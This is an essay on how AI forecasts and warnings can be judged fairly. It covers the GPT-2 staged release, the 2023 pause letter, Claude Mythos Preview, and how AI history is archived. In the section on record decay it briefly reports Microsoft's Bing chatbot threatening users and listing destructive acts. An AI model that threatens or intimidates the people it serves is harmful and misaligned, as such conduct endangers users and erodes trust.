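Of the 62 predictions that the study counted as expert, 21, or 34%, put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 others, or 39%. That is a real cluster, but about a third of predictions is far too few to say that AI is "always" predicted to be that far off. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures. They also tested the joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55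 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, noticed that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the study had apparently used the label "expert authority" from a column for how each person reached a prediction. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three others had predictions in both groups, so the study was partly comparing people with themselves. Brad Darrach was also listed under "expert authority", which suggests that the disputed *Life* quotation had become a data point. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) confirmed the error and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

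Armstrong then sorted the predictors by occupation and redid the analysis. The first row of the table covers researchers who work directly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI).

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
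| All | 36% | 22% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse", but still saw a preference for predictions of 10 to 25 years in every group except the last. The groups no longer look alike, though, because such predictions are most common among people who have staked their careers on general AI or on writing about the future, and about half as common among ordinary AI researchers.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* discusses a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Someone who said in 1970 that AI would take a century could not have been proved wrong by 2012, so the failed predictions are bound to be mostly ones that AI would arrive soon, whatever people expected at the time. Their resemblance to the full set is therefore no evidence that recent forecasters are repeating old errors. Comparing predictions from before and after 2000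 directly is fairer, and AI Impacts did find similar predicted waiting times in that comparison.

*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how AI Impacts also cleaned the collection by removing duplicates, repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and survey results that had counted as single predictions. After some additions, the collection had 65 predictions. The six from before 1980 all gave waiting times below the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling above or below the median, the chance of all six falling below it would be 1 in 64, so the early predictions look unusually optimistic. But the six came from a small circle of people, so they were not independent. Minsky, for example, said in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his view.

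The six statements are also ones that people chose to make in public. When AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people, the surveys tended to give dates roughly a decade later. People with exciting expectations are presumably more likely to announce them. No such comparison is possible for the 1960s because there is no known survey from before 1972, and researchers who thought human-level AI was a century away had little reason to say so publicly.

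## The withheld GPT-2 model of 2019 and how warnings are judged later

Wiener's undated warning was still hard to judge twenty years later, and a much better documented warning from 2019 has also proved hard to judge. In February of that year OpenAI, then a non-profit research company in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version because people might misuse it. The documents from 2019 support only part of what many people now remember, which is that OpenAI called the model "too dangerous to release", released it anyway nine months later, and saw nothing much happen.

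### What OpenAI wrote in February 2019

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a text. GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for a page or more and stay roughly on the subject. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit and Miley Cyrus. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

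They listed four things that people might do with such systems for malicious purposes:

- generate misleading news articles;
- impersonate others online;
- automate abusive or faked posts on social media;
- automate spam and phishing.

OpenAI gave no probability or date for any of the harms it warned of. It released a much smaller version of the model and withheld the larger versions, the training code and the data. It called this an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it again in six months. It conceded that some other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it, but believed the delay would limit how many could do so at first and give the field time to talk.

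OpenAI was firmer in parts of the post, stating that GPT-2 and similar work on images, audio and video "are reducing the cost of generating fake content". It also expected that these concerns might grow over time, so the warning was partly about models that did not exist yet.

People at OpenAI later put more weight on this. Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, quotes a senior member of the company who called the withholding "also a symbolic thing". This person argued that if researchers did not start changing their publishing habits while it seemed like a joke, they would not be ready when it mattered, and also remembered being alarmed by how well the model wrote fake news about Theresa May. These are recollections from a year or more afterwards, but OpenAI's 2018 charter had already predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what the company published,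 so the symbolic purpose was probably not invented later.

### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI released the model in four sizes. (It first gave the three smaller ones as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later revised the figures.)

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI wrote about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Four possible misuses of such systems |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the small model, but many others could already train one like it |
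| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2; people found its articles almost as convincing as real ones |
| November | 1.5 billion | "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. The researchers divided possible attackers into three tiers, from curious amateurs to state-sponsored groups, and watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but nobody writing code to do it. The people in these discussions showed little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. The researchers thought press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussions, so OpenAI's warning may have created some of the interest in misuse that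 OpenAI was worried about.

OpenAI concluded that threats from the lower tiers of attackers "are not as immediate as we previously thought". It could not conclude the same about governments or organised criminals, because they do not plan on public forums. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

The outside researchers with early access to the larger models were less reassuring. A group at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on the writings of white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists, and got usable propaganda for each ideology. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people hand-picked news stories that GPT-2 had written. In one group, 72% found the stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

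Software could not reliably catch such text either. OpenAI's detector was right about 95% of the time, and the company thought a working system might need 99.9% or more. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector errs on 5% of each kind, it will catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also wrongly flag 495 written by people.

OpenAI still released the full model in November, and gave several reasons besides the lack of visible misuse. The credibility score that the Cornell researchers measured had risen only from 6.72 to 6.91 out of 10 between the last two model sizes. Others had released larger models since August. OpenAI also wanted to finish the experiment so that later developers could study a complete example. None of these reasons implies that the original concern was wrong.

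### How the warning became "too dangerous to release"

The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's post. It came from the press. The day after the post, Cockburn (2019) attributed the judgement to OpenAI in both the headline and the first sentence of his *Independent* article, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, though every passage he quoted from the company was milder. *Wired* had a similar headline, and the *Guardian* told readers to "Brace for the robot apocalypse", according to an essay on Zeus News.

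OpenAI was partly to blame. It had emailed selected journalists in advance, and The Next Web described the email as half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing models in general. The company's position was hard to convey in a headline. According to the same article, OpenAI did not know the model to be dangerous but was not completely sure that it wasn't.

By November 2019, a headline in *The Verge*, preserved in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous*, called GPT-2 the AI that OpenAI "said was too dangerous to share". Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reported that OpenAI had declared the model "too dangerous to release", presenting a journalist's summary as a quotation.

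The summary has some basis. OpenAI did hold the model back because of what people might do with it, and many reasonable readers would say this meant OpenAI thought it too dangerous to release for the time being. But the summary leaves out OpenAI's doubt, its promise to reconsider, and the kind of danger it had in mind, which was fake articles and spam, not a catastrophe. Without those details, the November release looks like an embarrassed retreat.

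### The researchers' objections and OpenAI's replies

Machine-learning researchers were mostly hostile to the decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote a day after the announcement that they saw nothing special in the model and no reason for OpenAI to withhold it except publicity. François Chollet, who wrote a widely used machine-learning library, accused OpenAI of fear-mongering. According to Lawfare, others suggested that the company rename itself "ClosedAI". At the end of the year, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that people who worked on AI policy had mostly been pleased, even if they did not think this particular model very risky.

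Shevlane explains well why critics accused OpenAI of hype. A lab that calls its model risky because it can do something new is also claiming credit for that ability, and academics already thought that company labs took too much credit. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was "dangerous now" because it had beaten the previous best by 0.8 on a standard measure.

The complaint about evidence was stronger. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks without rigorously assessing them, and had let a few journalists use the full model before researchers could. EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of its decision as "responsible disclosure". In computer security, that term means telling a software maker about a flaw and waiting for a fix before publishing. Nobody could fix the public's willingness to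 believe fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the full model. OpenAI addressed part of this criticism in May, when it began sharing the larger models with outside researchers.

Others thought withholding the model was futile. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, told a panel that it would hurt students and academics with few resources and do little to stop malicious people from copying the work, as VentureBeat reported. Her prediction about copying soon proved right. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained his own version and announced that he would release it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. In August two researchers at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. A delay can fail much faster, as it did in 2022 when the image model Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its makers had begun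 a staged release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that a technology that deceives people loses most of its power once they know about it, whereas secrecy may be the only defence against a bomb. He gave the example of Photoshop, which did not destroy society because everyone has heard of it. He added that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse, and that OpenAI should commit to a release date if it wanted a delay. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, said that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The Cornell results support the reply, at least for 2019. Readers who noticed errors in GPT-2's articles often explained them away because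 the story seemed plausible.

OpenAI's staff mostly defended the decision to be cautious, not the claim that the model was dangerous. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage said they were not highly confident that people would use the model for more good than harm. Jack Clark, the company's policy director, wrote that part of the idea was "to have this conversation so we can figure out better approaches". It is hard to say what evidence would have shown either statement was wrong.

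### Why a warning is harder to score than a forecast

Anyone can calculate a forecast's Brier score once its date arrives. Warnings are harder to judge, mainly because the person giving one expects harm only if people fail to act.

An accurate warning can score badly because people acted on it. Suppose a harm has a 40% probability if nobody acts, and heeding the warning cuts that to 5%. The warning is about the 40% risk, but if people heed it, nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. There is then a 95% chance that no harm follows. If none does, a judge who grades the 40% as an ordinary forecast will give it a Brier score of 0.16, against 0.0025 for a forecast of 5% (lower is better).

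Ignored warnings are easier to check, but a warning can be sensible even when the harm is unlikely. If the harm would cost *L* and preventing it costs *C*, acting pays on average when

(*p* − *r*)*L* > *C*.

If a loss would be a hundred times the cost of preventing it, a 2% risk of that loss is well worth removing. But if everyone ignored fifty warnings of such risks, about forty-nine of the losses would not happen. Calling any of those forty-nine warnings foolish because the loss didn't happen would be outcome bias. A judge would need a long run of similar warnings to find out whether the risk was 2% and not 0.02%, and there is rarely one for a new technology.

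OpenAI's warning also gave no probability or deadline, and it did not clearly distinguish between GPT-2 and later models. Gaps like these make a warning hard to judge fairly. They also protect whoever gave it, because there is no date by which it can be proved wrong.

### The Year 2000 bug

People who defend an unfulfilled warning usually bring up the Year 2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Programmers worked on the problem for more than a decade, and estimates of the worldwide cost ran to $300 billion or more. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people decided that the warning had been a false alarm, while the programmers said that their fixes had worked, and the lack of serious failures is consistent with both explanations.

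We can choose between them by looking at places that did little to prepare. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States or Britain and had few serious failures. Many American schools and small businesses made no repairs and also got through January 2000. If unrepaired computers had been about to bring down whole economies, some of these places should have been in visible trouble. This is good evidence that the most alarming predictions were wrong.

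It is weaker evidence that the repairs were a waste. Countries did not decide at random whether to prepare, and those that spent little tended to depend less on the old custom-written systems that ran large banks and government departments. A bank can't correct a million accounts by hand the way a small shop can correct an invoice. Countries that spent little also benefited from other people's work, because suppliers sent corrected software to all their customers and latecomers could learn which equipment was safe to ignore. Some systems did fail, including a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so that more than 150 of them got wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

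The Y2K bug was real, the big institutions probably needed to fix it, and the talk of planes falling from the sky was unfounded. Some of the money spent on fixes was probably wasted. We can say this much because the warning was unusually easy to examine. It had a known mechanism and an exact date, and anyone could test it by setting a computer's clock forward, whereas few warnings about AI have any of these features.

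### Judging GPT-2 and the pause letter

A fair judge can still ask what harm any warning described, what likelihood, timeframe and conditions it gave, and what people did in response. The table applies these questions to the GPT-2 warning and to the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, published in March 2023. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, which called on all AI labs to stop for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

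| | GPT-2, 2019 | Pause letter, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Fake news, impersonation, abuse, spam and phishing | Propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace people, loss of control of civilization |
| Likelihood | No figure | No figure |
| Deadline | None, but a review after six months | None; six months was the length of the pause |
| Conditions | Anyone can use the full model, or a better one | Labs keep building stronger systems before they can manage the risks |
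| Response | A nine-month delay, outside research, a detector | No leading lab announced a pause |

OpenAI was right about the kind of harm it warned of with GPT-2 but, by its own later account, too worried about how soon amateurs would cause it. The misuses it named arrived with later models. In 2024 the company reported that covert influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its newer systems to write comments and articles but had not attracted much of an audience. OpenAI never said how likely it considered these misuses in 2019, so nobody can grade that judgment.

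The labs refused to pause, so nobody judging the letter has to guess what would have happened without a pause. Labs trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4, and by December 2026 people had not lost control of civilization. That counts against anyone who expected disaster soon after GPT-4. The letter did not predict this, but it also gave no date or level of capability at which its signatories would admit that they had worried too much.

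The letter described the labs as building systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". That claim was about 2023, so a judge can already check it against what the labs knew then.

### The comparison with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners. Several writers were immediately reminded of GPT-2. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* said that promoting safety worries while withholding the model "comes right out of OpenAI's early playbook", but concluded that the caution might be justified.

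The Decoder saw an important difference in the evidence. OpenAI had shown some text samples and a list of possible harms, whereas Anthropic could point to thousands of vulnerabilities that Mythos had found in operating systems and browsers. A vulnerability is also much easier to check than the persuasive power of a fake article, because an expert can test whether the attack works. And this time there were software makers to warn, so EFF's objection to the phrase "responsible disclosure" mostly doesn't apply.

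The two releases also ended differently. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that on 9 June Anthropic made a model called Fable 5 generally available and offered Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Fable 5 came with safeguards that limit what users can do, which *Behold Mythos!* called unprecedented. OpenAI could not impose such limits on GPT-2 once people had downloaded it.

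Mythos may still prove hard to judge. If software makers repair the flaws in time, few attacks will follow, and people will argue about whether the danger was ever real, as they did about the Y2K bug in January 2000. The shorthand used for GPT-2 has also returned. Nature's *Too dangerous to release* reported that Anthropic had announced a model "too dangerous to be released to the public". Anyone who judges Anthropic's warning later should start from the company's own words.

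### The dispute over crying wolf

Critics now cite GPT-2 and the pause letter as false alarms raised by people worried about AI. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said at a panel in December 2024 that people were starting to discount such predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) makes the harsher argument that frightening predictions are free advertising for the companies that make them. Jones adds that journalists repeat these predictions without asking for evidence, and that the public hears less about everyday harms such as copyright theft. The point about motives is fair, since a company that gains from looking powerful is not a neutral source on its own power. Reporters should ask exactly how the harm would happen.

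Jones is less convincing on the track record. Several of the failed predictions in the essay are promises rather than warnings, such as Bill Gates's in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years. They show that technology executives are poor forecasters. One warning that Jones mocks does have a number and a rough date: Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years. That could not have been proved wrong by October 2026. Even everyone being alive in 2036 would not refute it, because Hubinger considered that outcome 90% likely.

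Defenders of the warnings reply that critics seldom quote a dated prediction of catastrophe that has failed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, a range that runs to 2043. Defenders add that someone can propose a rule for powerful models without predicting disaster if it isn't adopted. People who sincerely raise a false alarm are mistaken, but they aren't lying like the boy in Aesop's fable, who knows there is no wolf.

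The defence is weakest where safety groups asked for strict rules on models that turned out to be harmless. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, proposed outside audits and tight security for models whose training took as few as 10²³ arithmetic operations. It also wanted developers to withdraw any model they could not show to be "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released Llama 2, which exceeded that threshold, for anyone to download. People understandably remember the proposal as a failed forecast, though it was not one.

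Warnings that disaster could come at any moment are harder to judge because they have no deadline. In early 2025, one defender of AI safety advocates accepted this problem and wrote that the charge of crying wolf would be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity had appeared within ten years. That gives critics a date, 2035, to hold the advocates to, which the pause letter did not.

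## Newsletters, oral histories and archives of AI since 2016

Judging an old warning fairly requires knowing what else its readers were seeing and thinking at the time. For warnings from the 1960s, this means searching through talks and magazine articles. It is easier for warnings made since 2016, because several writers and organisations have kept regular records of AI as events unfold. These records differ considerably in what they include and in whether anyone goes back to correct them.

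### The main records and who writes them

Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director during the GPT-2 dispute and later co-founded Anthropic, has written a weekly newsletter called Import AI since 2016. He describes it as an attempt to document the frontier of AI research and make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people. He summarises selected new research papers and adds what he thinks they imply. The newsletter has more than 100,000 readers, according to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. According to the blogger jacobbrooke95 (2026), Clark reported without alarm in issue 450 that the average number of steps AI systems completed in a cyberattack without help had risen from 1.7 in August 2024 to 9.8 in February 2026.

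According to *Jack Clark* (YesPress), every issue also ends with a short science-fiction story by Clark. Nobody could score a story as a forecast, but hundreds of dated ones are decent evidence of what worried a well-placed person in a given week.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader, began his weekly AI posts in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, was producing threats against its users. He wrote in *AI #1* that he would mostly leave out technical material, speculation about how AGI might arrive, and anything that had not come to light that week. He also wrote that "I am an amateur here the same way I am one everywhere else", and that working fast left experts little chance to check his drafts. Some corrections therefore came after publication. According to a note on the forum LessWrong, which carries copies of his posts, he was still editing in response to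 late feedback, and the newest version was on Substack.

The software developer Simon Willison keeps a blog of short dated entries, many of them a link or a quotation with a few sentences of comment. He has tagged more than 2,300 of them "ai". He writes about whatever catches his attention, often within hours, so the blog is a better record of what a working programmer noticed than of the field as a whole.

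*The Scaling Era* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with Gavin Leech, is an oral history made up of extracts, arranged by topic, from Patel's interviews with AI researchers, company heads and critics. The speakers did not know what would happen next, but Patel and Leech chose the extracts afterwards, so hindsight could have influenced the selection. Readers can check the selection against the interview transcripts, which Patel also publishes.

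The International AI Safety Report is slower and more official. Governments asked for it after a summit in Britain in November 2023. Nearly a hundred experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, worked on the first full edition, which came out in January 2025. The report summarises published research, and new editions and shorter updates keep it current.

The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, collects reports of harm involving AI. People submit news articles, court filings and similar documents, and editors decide whether each describes a new event or one already in the database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules for inclusion. The event must be specific, the AI system must be a factor without which the harm or near harm probably would not have happened in much the same way, and at least one source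 must support the essentials. The editors do not decide whether an allegation is true, and they use words such as "allegedly" in their titles to make this clear.

Some of these rules affect what readers can conclude from the database. It counts as a near harm when a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, so the database is a poor guide to how often safeguards work. Forecasts and laboratory demonstrations also don't count as incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) says that two years after the launch, the editors had a backlog of reports about risks that had not yet produced a harmful event. The editors now file such reports as "issues".

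The number of recorded incidents also depends on what becomes public. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a 2024 review of the database, notes that the European Union's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents to national authorities, which might eventually give a fuller count.

The database has sensible rules on corrections. Editors must keep a source's wording intact when they copy it, and attach later articles about the same event to the same record. They can revise their own titles and summaries. But notes on later developments, such as an investigation or a court ruling, are optional, so someone who reads only the summary may not learn how a case ended. Totals for a company can also change when editors relabel old records. A researcher who wants to know what the database contained on a given date needs an export from that date.

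All these records differ from a history compiled afterwards. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online list, starts with a seventeenth-century story about a golem. Its entry for Wiener's 1960 article mentions that a reader in 2013 noticed how closely the article matched the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Danto's ideal chronicler could not have written that comparison in 1960. Someone else's warning from the same year would have been much less likely to make the list if nobody had rediscovered it.

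### OpenAI's o3, on the day and a year later

OpenAI announced its o3 model in a live broadcast on 20 December 2024. Fifteen minutes before the broadcast, Willison (2024) admitted in *Live blog* that he had not followed the rumours closely because he could not tell whether they came from insiders or were "just excitable hype".

People were most impressed by o3's score on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. François Chollet, who had accused OpenAI of fear-mongering over GPT-2, created the test and had early access to the results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that the model scored 75.7% within a spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI's models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. The same day, Willison (2024) quoted Chollet's conclusion that "all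 intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3".

Willison also recorded, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, that the cheaper setting had cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. OpenAI gave no price for the expensive setting. If cost rose in proportion to computing, that setting would have cost about $1.15 million, or roughly $2,900 a puzzle.

Other writers recorded competing interpretations at the time. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* argued that the top ARC results of 2024 had depended on generating extra training examples and large numbers of candidate answers, whereas the test was meant to reward systems that need little of either. *OpenAI's o3*, in the newsletter Interconnects, predicted that models like o3 would soon start speeding up AI research, but left open whether better reasoning would be of much use in fields where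 answers can't be verified.

Writing of the International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December, fifteen days before OpenAI announced o3, so Bengio had to add a note about the model at the front before publication.

The early entries left out important facts. In April 2025, ARC Prize added a dated notice to its article that OpenAI had released o3 and had confirmed that this was not the version ARC Prize had tested. Everyone who wrote in December 2024 about what "o3" could do was describing a model that the public never got. OpenAI had also announced a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems on which the previous best was 2%. OpenAI had paid for the collection and had access to most of the hardest problems and their solutions. Epoch AI, which built the collection, disclosed this on the day OpenAI announced the score, but few people noticed until January.

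On 12 May 2025 Willison wrote that his sense of o3 as OpenAI's best model was "tarnished", because the company had released another model, o4-mini, alongside it. His review of 2025, published on the last day of the year, dated the turn to "reasoning" models from o3's predecessor, o1, and listed o3 among the models that followed in early 2025. In December 2025 ARC Prize also compared the o3 preview, whose result had startled Chollet, with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Pro. The newer model scored 90.5% for under $12 a puzzle, while ARC Prize now estimated that the o3 preview had cost about $4,500 a puzzle.

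The later accounts are better on cost and on where o3 fits in the sequence of models. But a reader who had only those would probably think o3 was an expected next step, and would not guess that the result surprised the man who designed the test. His surprise, recorded in the entries from December 2024, is more useful for judging who foresaw what.

### How the record decays

Some evidence disappears within seconds. Zvi described how the Bing chatbot wrote a *New York Times* reporter a list of destructive acts, which then vanished and was replaced by a refusal to discuss the topic. The philosopher Seth Lazar recorded a video of the chatbot threatening him and the message then vanishing. Microsoft soon limited each chat to five messages, so nobody could repeat the long conversations that had produced the strangest replies.

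Zvi often quotes other writers at great length. *AI #1* reproduces a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who guessed that the chatbot was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had adapted in a hurry. Microsoft confirmed the GPT-4 part of the guess the following month. Because Zvi quoted the comment instead of only linking to it, readers can still check the guess if the original is edited or taken offline.

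Links become less reliable with age. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 38% of the web pages it sampled from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves dated copies of many pages. These are better evidence than a post on the author's own site because the author can't alter them. But the Wayback Machine can't save private chatbot conversations, and its copies of a page may all date from before or all from after the change that matters.

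Hosted models are harder to save than web pages because outsiders never have a copy. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* scheduled several older models to shut down on 23 October 2026, including a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that the company had gone ahead with the shutdown. The pause letter had used GPT-4 as its yardstick, and anyone who wants to know what it could do must now rely mostly on written accounts. OpenAI has scheduled o3 and GPT-5 to shut down on 11 December 2026, and the remaining main versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but its own table shows that it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o.

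GPT-2 is much better preserved because OpenAI eventually let everyone download it. A sceptic can still run the model and see how good its fake news was.

Even a genuine saved conversation can give a false idea of how a model usually behaved. Models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model gives an alarming reply to a certain question one time in twenty. If twenty people ask it, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them gets the alarming reply, and that is the one people will share. While the model is still available, anyone can check how common the reply is by asking the question another hundred times.

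In *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save*, the historian Dan Cohen (2026) reports that Claude returned a different set of articles each time he gave it the same query. A footnote naming the model therefore doesn't tell a later scholar which sources the model searched. He doubts that anyone will be able to reconstruct what happened when several AI agents work in parallel for hours.

### Proposals and promises

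Cohen would save what is easy to save, including the text files that instruct the AI system, the conversation history, and summaries that the system could write as it works and deposit in a university archive. Anthropic's research software already keeps some of this with each result. Cohen is less hopeful about preserving the models. Archivists normally keep old software usable by imitating the old computer on a new one or by converting files to newer formats, and he doubts that either method will work for huge models that outsiders can't download. He thinks recreating a scholar's AI tools might be impossible in five years, let alone fifty.

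Others have called for preserving AI systems themselves. Wiegert (2025), in *Preserving AI*, relayed Thomas Padilla's warning that future scholars may otherwise be unable to understand how AI shaped society. *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025) argues that preservation has to cover the training data and supporting software as well as the model, and that archivists have yet to agree on which properties of an AI system matter. These are mostly plans. Trevor Owens of the American Institute of Physics considers the technical problem of storing digital information for a century largely solved, and worries more about whether institutions will stay committed (*Trevor Owens*, Harvard Library Innovation Lab). He and Cohen can both be right, because storing a file is much easier than making sure it can still be run.

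The most concrete promise from a developer is about weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models and the possibility, which it calls speculative, that models have morally relevant preferences. It does not promise to keep the models running, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

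Zvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the commitment but objected to its time limit. He suggested that Anthropic also arrange for someone else to take over the weights if the company failed. Historians also can't use weights held by a company unless it gives them access.

Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to others on request. The company made no such commitment for its other models. Anthropic also asks each retiring model about its development and use, and keeps the answers. It concedes that the setting can bias them. The answers may interest later researchers as samples of the model's output, but they are a poor source on how Anthropic built it.

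OpenAI's retirement policy covers notice periods and replacements but includes nothing about keeping weights. Some of its customers have asked for the weights. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported on a proposal that a user called BlueBeba posted in October 2026. BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights as an archive and keep its training data and methods secret, and compared this to handing over the cooked dish without the recipe. This would let people use the model again and cost OpenAI little to run. But OpenAI would be unable to withdraw the model after releasing it, which was the worry about GPT-2.

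### The physicists' archives

Physicists faced a similar problem when their experiments grew to involve hundreds of people. In 2001 the American Institute of Physics finished a ten-year study of collaborations between three or more institutions. Its researchers interviewed more than 600 participants in nearly 60 experiments. Physics Today's *AIP Urges Documenting Big Physics for Posterity* (2001) summarises the institute's advice. Joan Warnow-Blewett, who led the work, said that when an experiment is spread over many institutions, nobody feels responsible for the documents.

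The study recommended that archivists get involved while scientists are still planning a project. Archivists should find out which committees make the real decisions and keep the initial proposals and other core records of every big collaboration. For the most important projects they should keep more, including internal mailings and the papers of group leaders and engineers. Warnow-Blewett estimated that about 5% of the records were worth saving, and that saving them would cost less than 1% of grants. Deborah Day, an archivist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, said that when archivists come late, web pages disappear, scientists leave, paper gets lost, and "at that point there is no history except memory".

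The advice to start early applies directly to AI, where OpenAI can withdraw a model less than three years after releasing it. The advice on ranking is riskier. The US Department of Energy adopted a version of it that keeps significant documents from groundbreaking projects permanently, those from important projects for 25 years and those from the rest for 10. Somebody has to decide which projects are groundbreaking, and the study of diplomatic cables suggests that people are bad at predicting what historians will want. Visitors to the Scripps archive, for example, now come mainly for the files from each leg of the Deep Sea Drilling Project's voyages. Nobody was in charge of keeping those files, and at first nobody realised they would be permanently valuable.

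Storage is cheaper than it was in 2001, so an AI archive could afford to keep far more than 5% of the text. However, the archive would have less power to collect that text. The Department of Energy can make rules for the laboratories it funds, but private companies built most of the leading AI models and decide for themselves which internal papers to keep.

### Chroniclers with a stake

Several of the people keeping these records have a stake in the events they record. Clark is the clearest example, since his own company competes in the field he reports on. He states his job in the newsletter's description, so readers can allow for it when he praises a result or calls one dangerous. It is harder to allow for what he leaves out, because he presumably knows a good deal about unreleased models that he can't publish, and readers can't tell whether he skipped a subject because it was dull or confidential.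 His job also leaves him well placed to recognise important papers early.

Zvi has no AI company to protect, but he firmly believes that AI could kill everyone. In his first weekly post, he included a section for bad arguments about AI safety and urged readers not to do work that makes the problem worse. His summaries of people he disagrees with need checking against the originals, and his long quotations make this fairly easy. Bengio signed the pause letter in 2023, though the report he chairs does not recommend particular policies.

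A strong prior view can also make an entry more convincing. Chollet had long doubted that language models alone would lead to general intelligence, so his surprise at o3 is better evidence than OpenAI's enthusiasm for its own product. But he was not neutral either, because the announcement brought his test a lot of attention.

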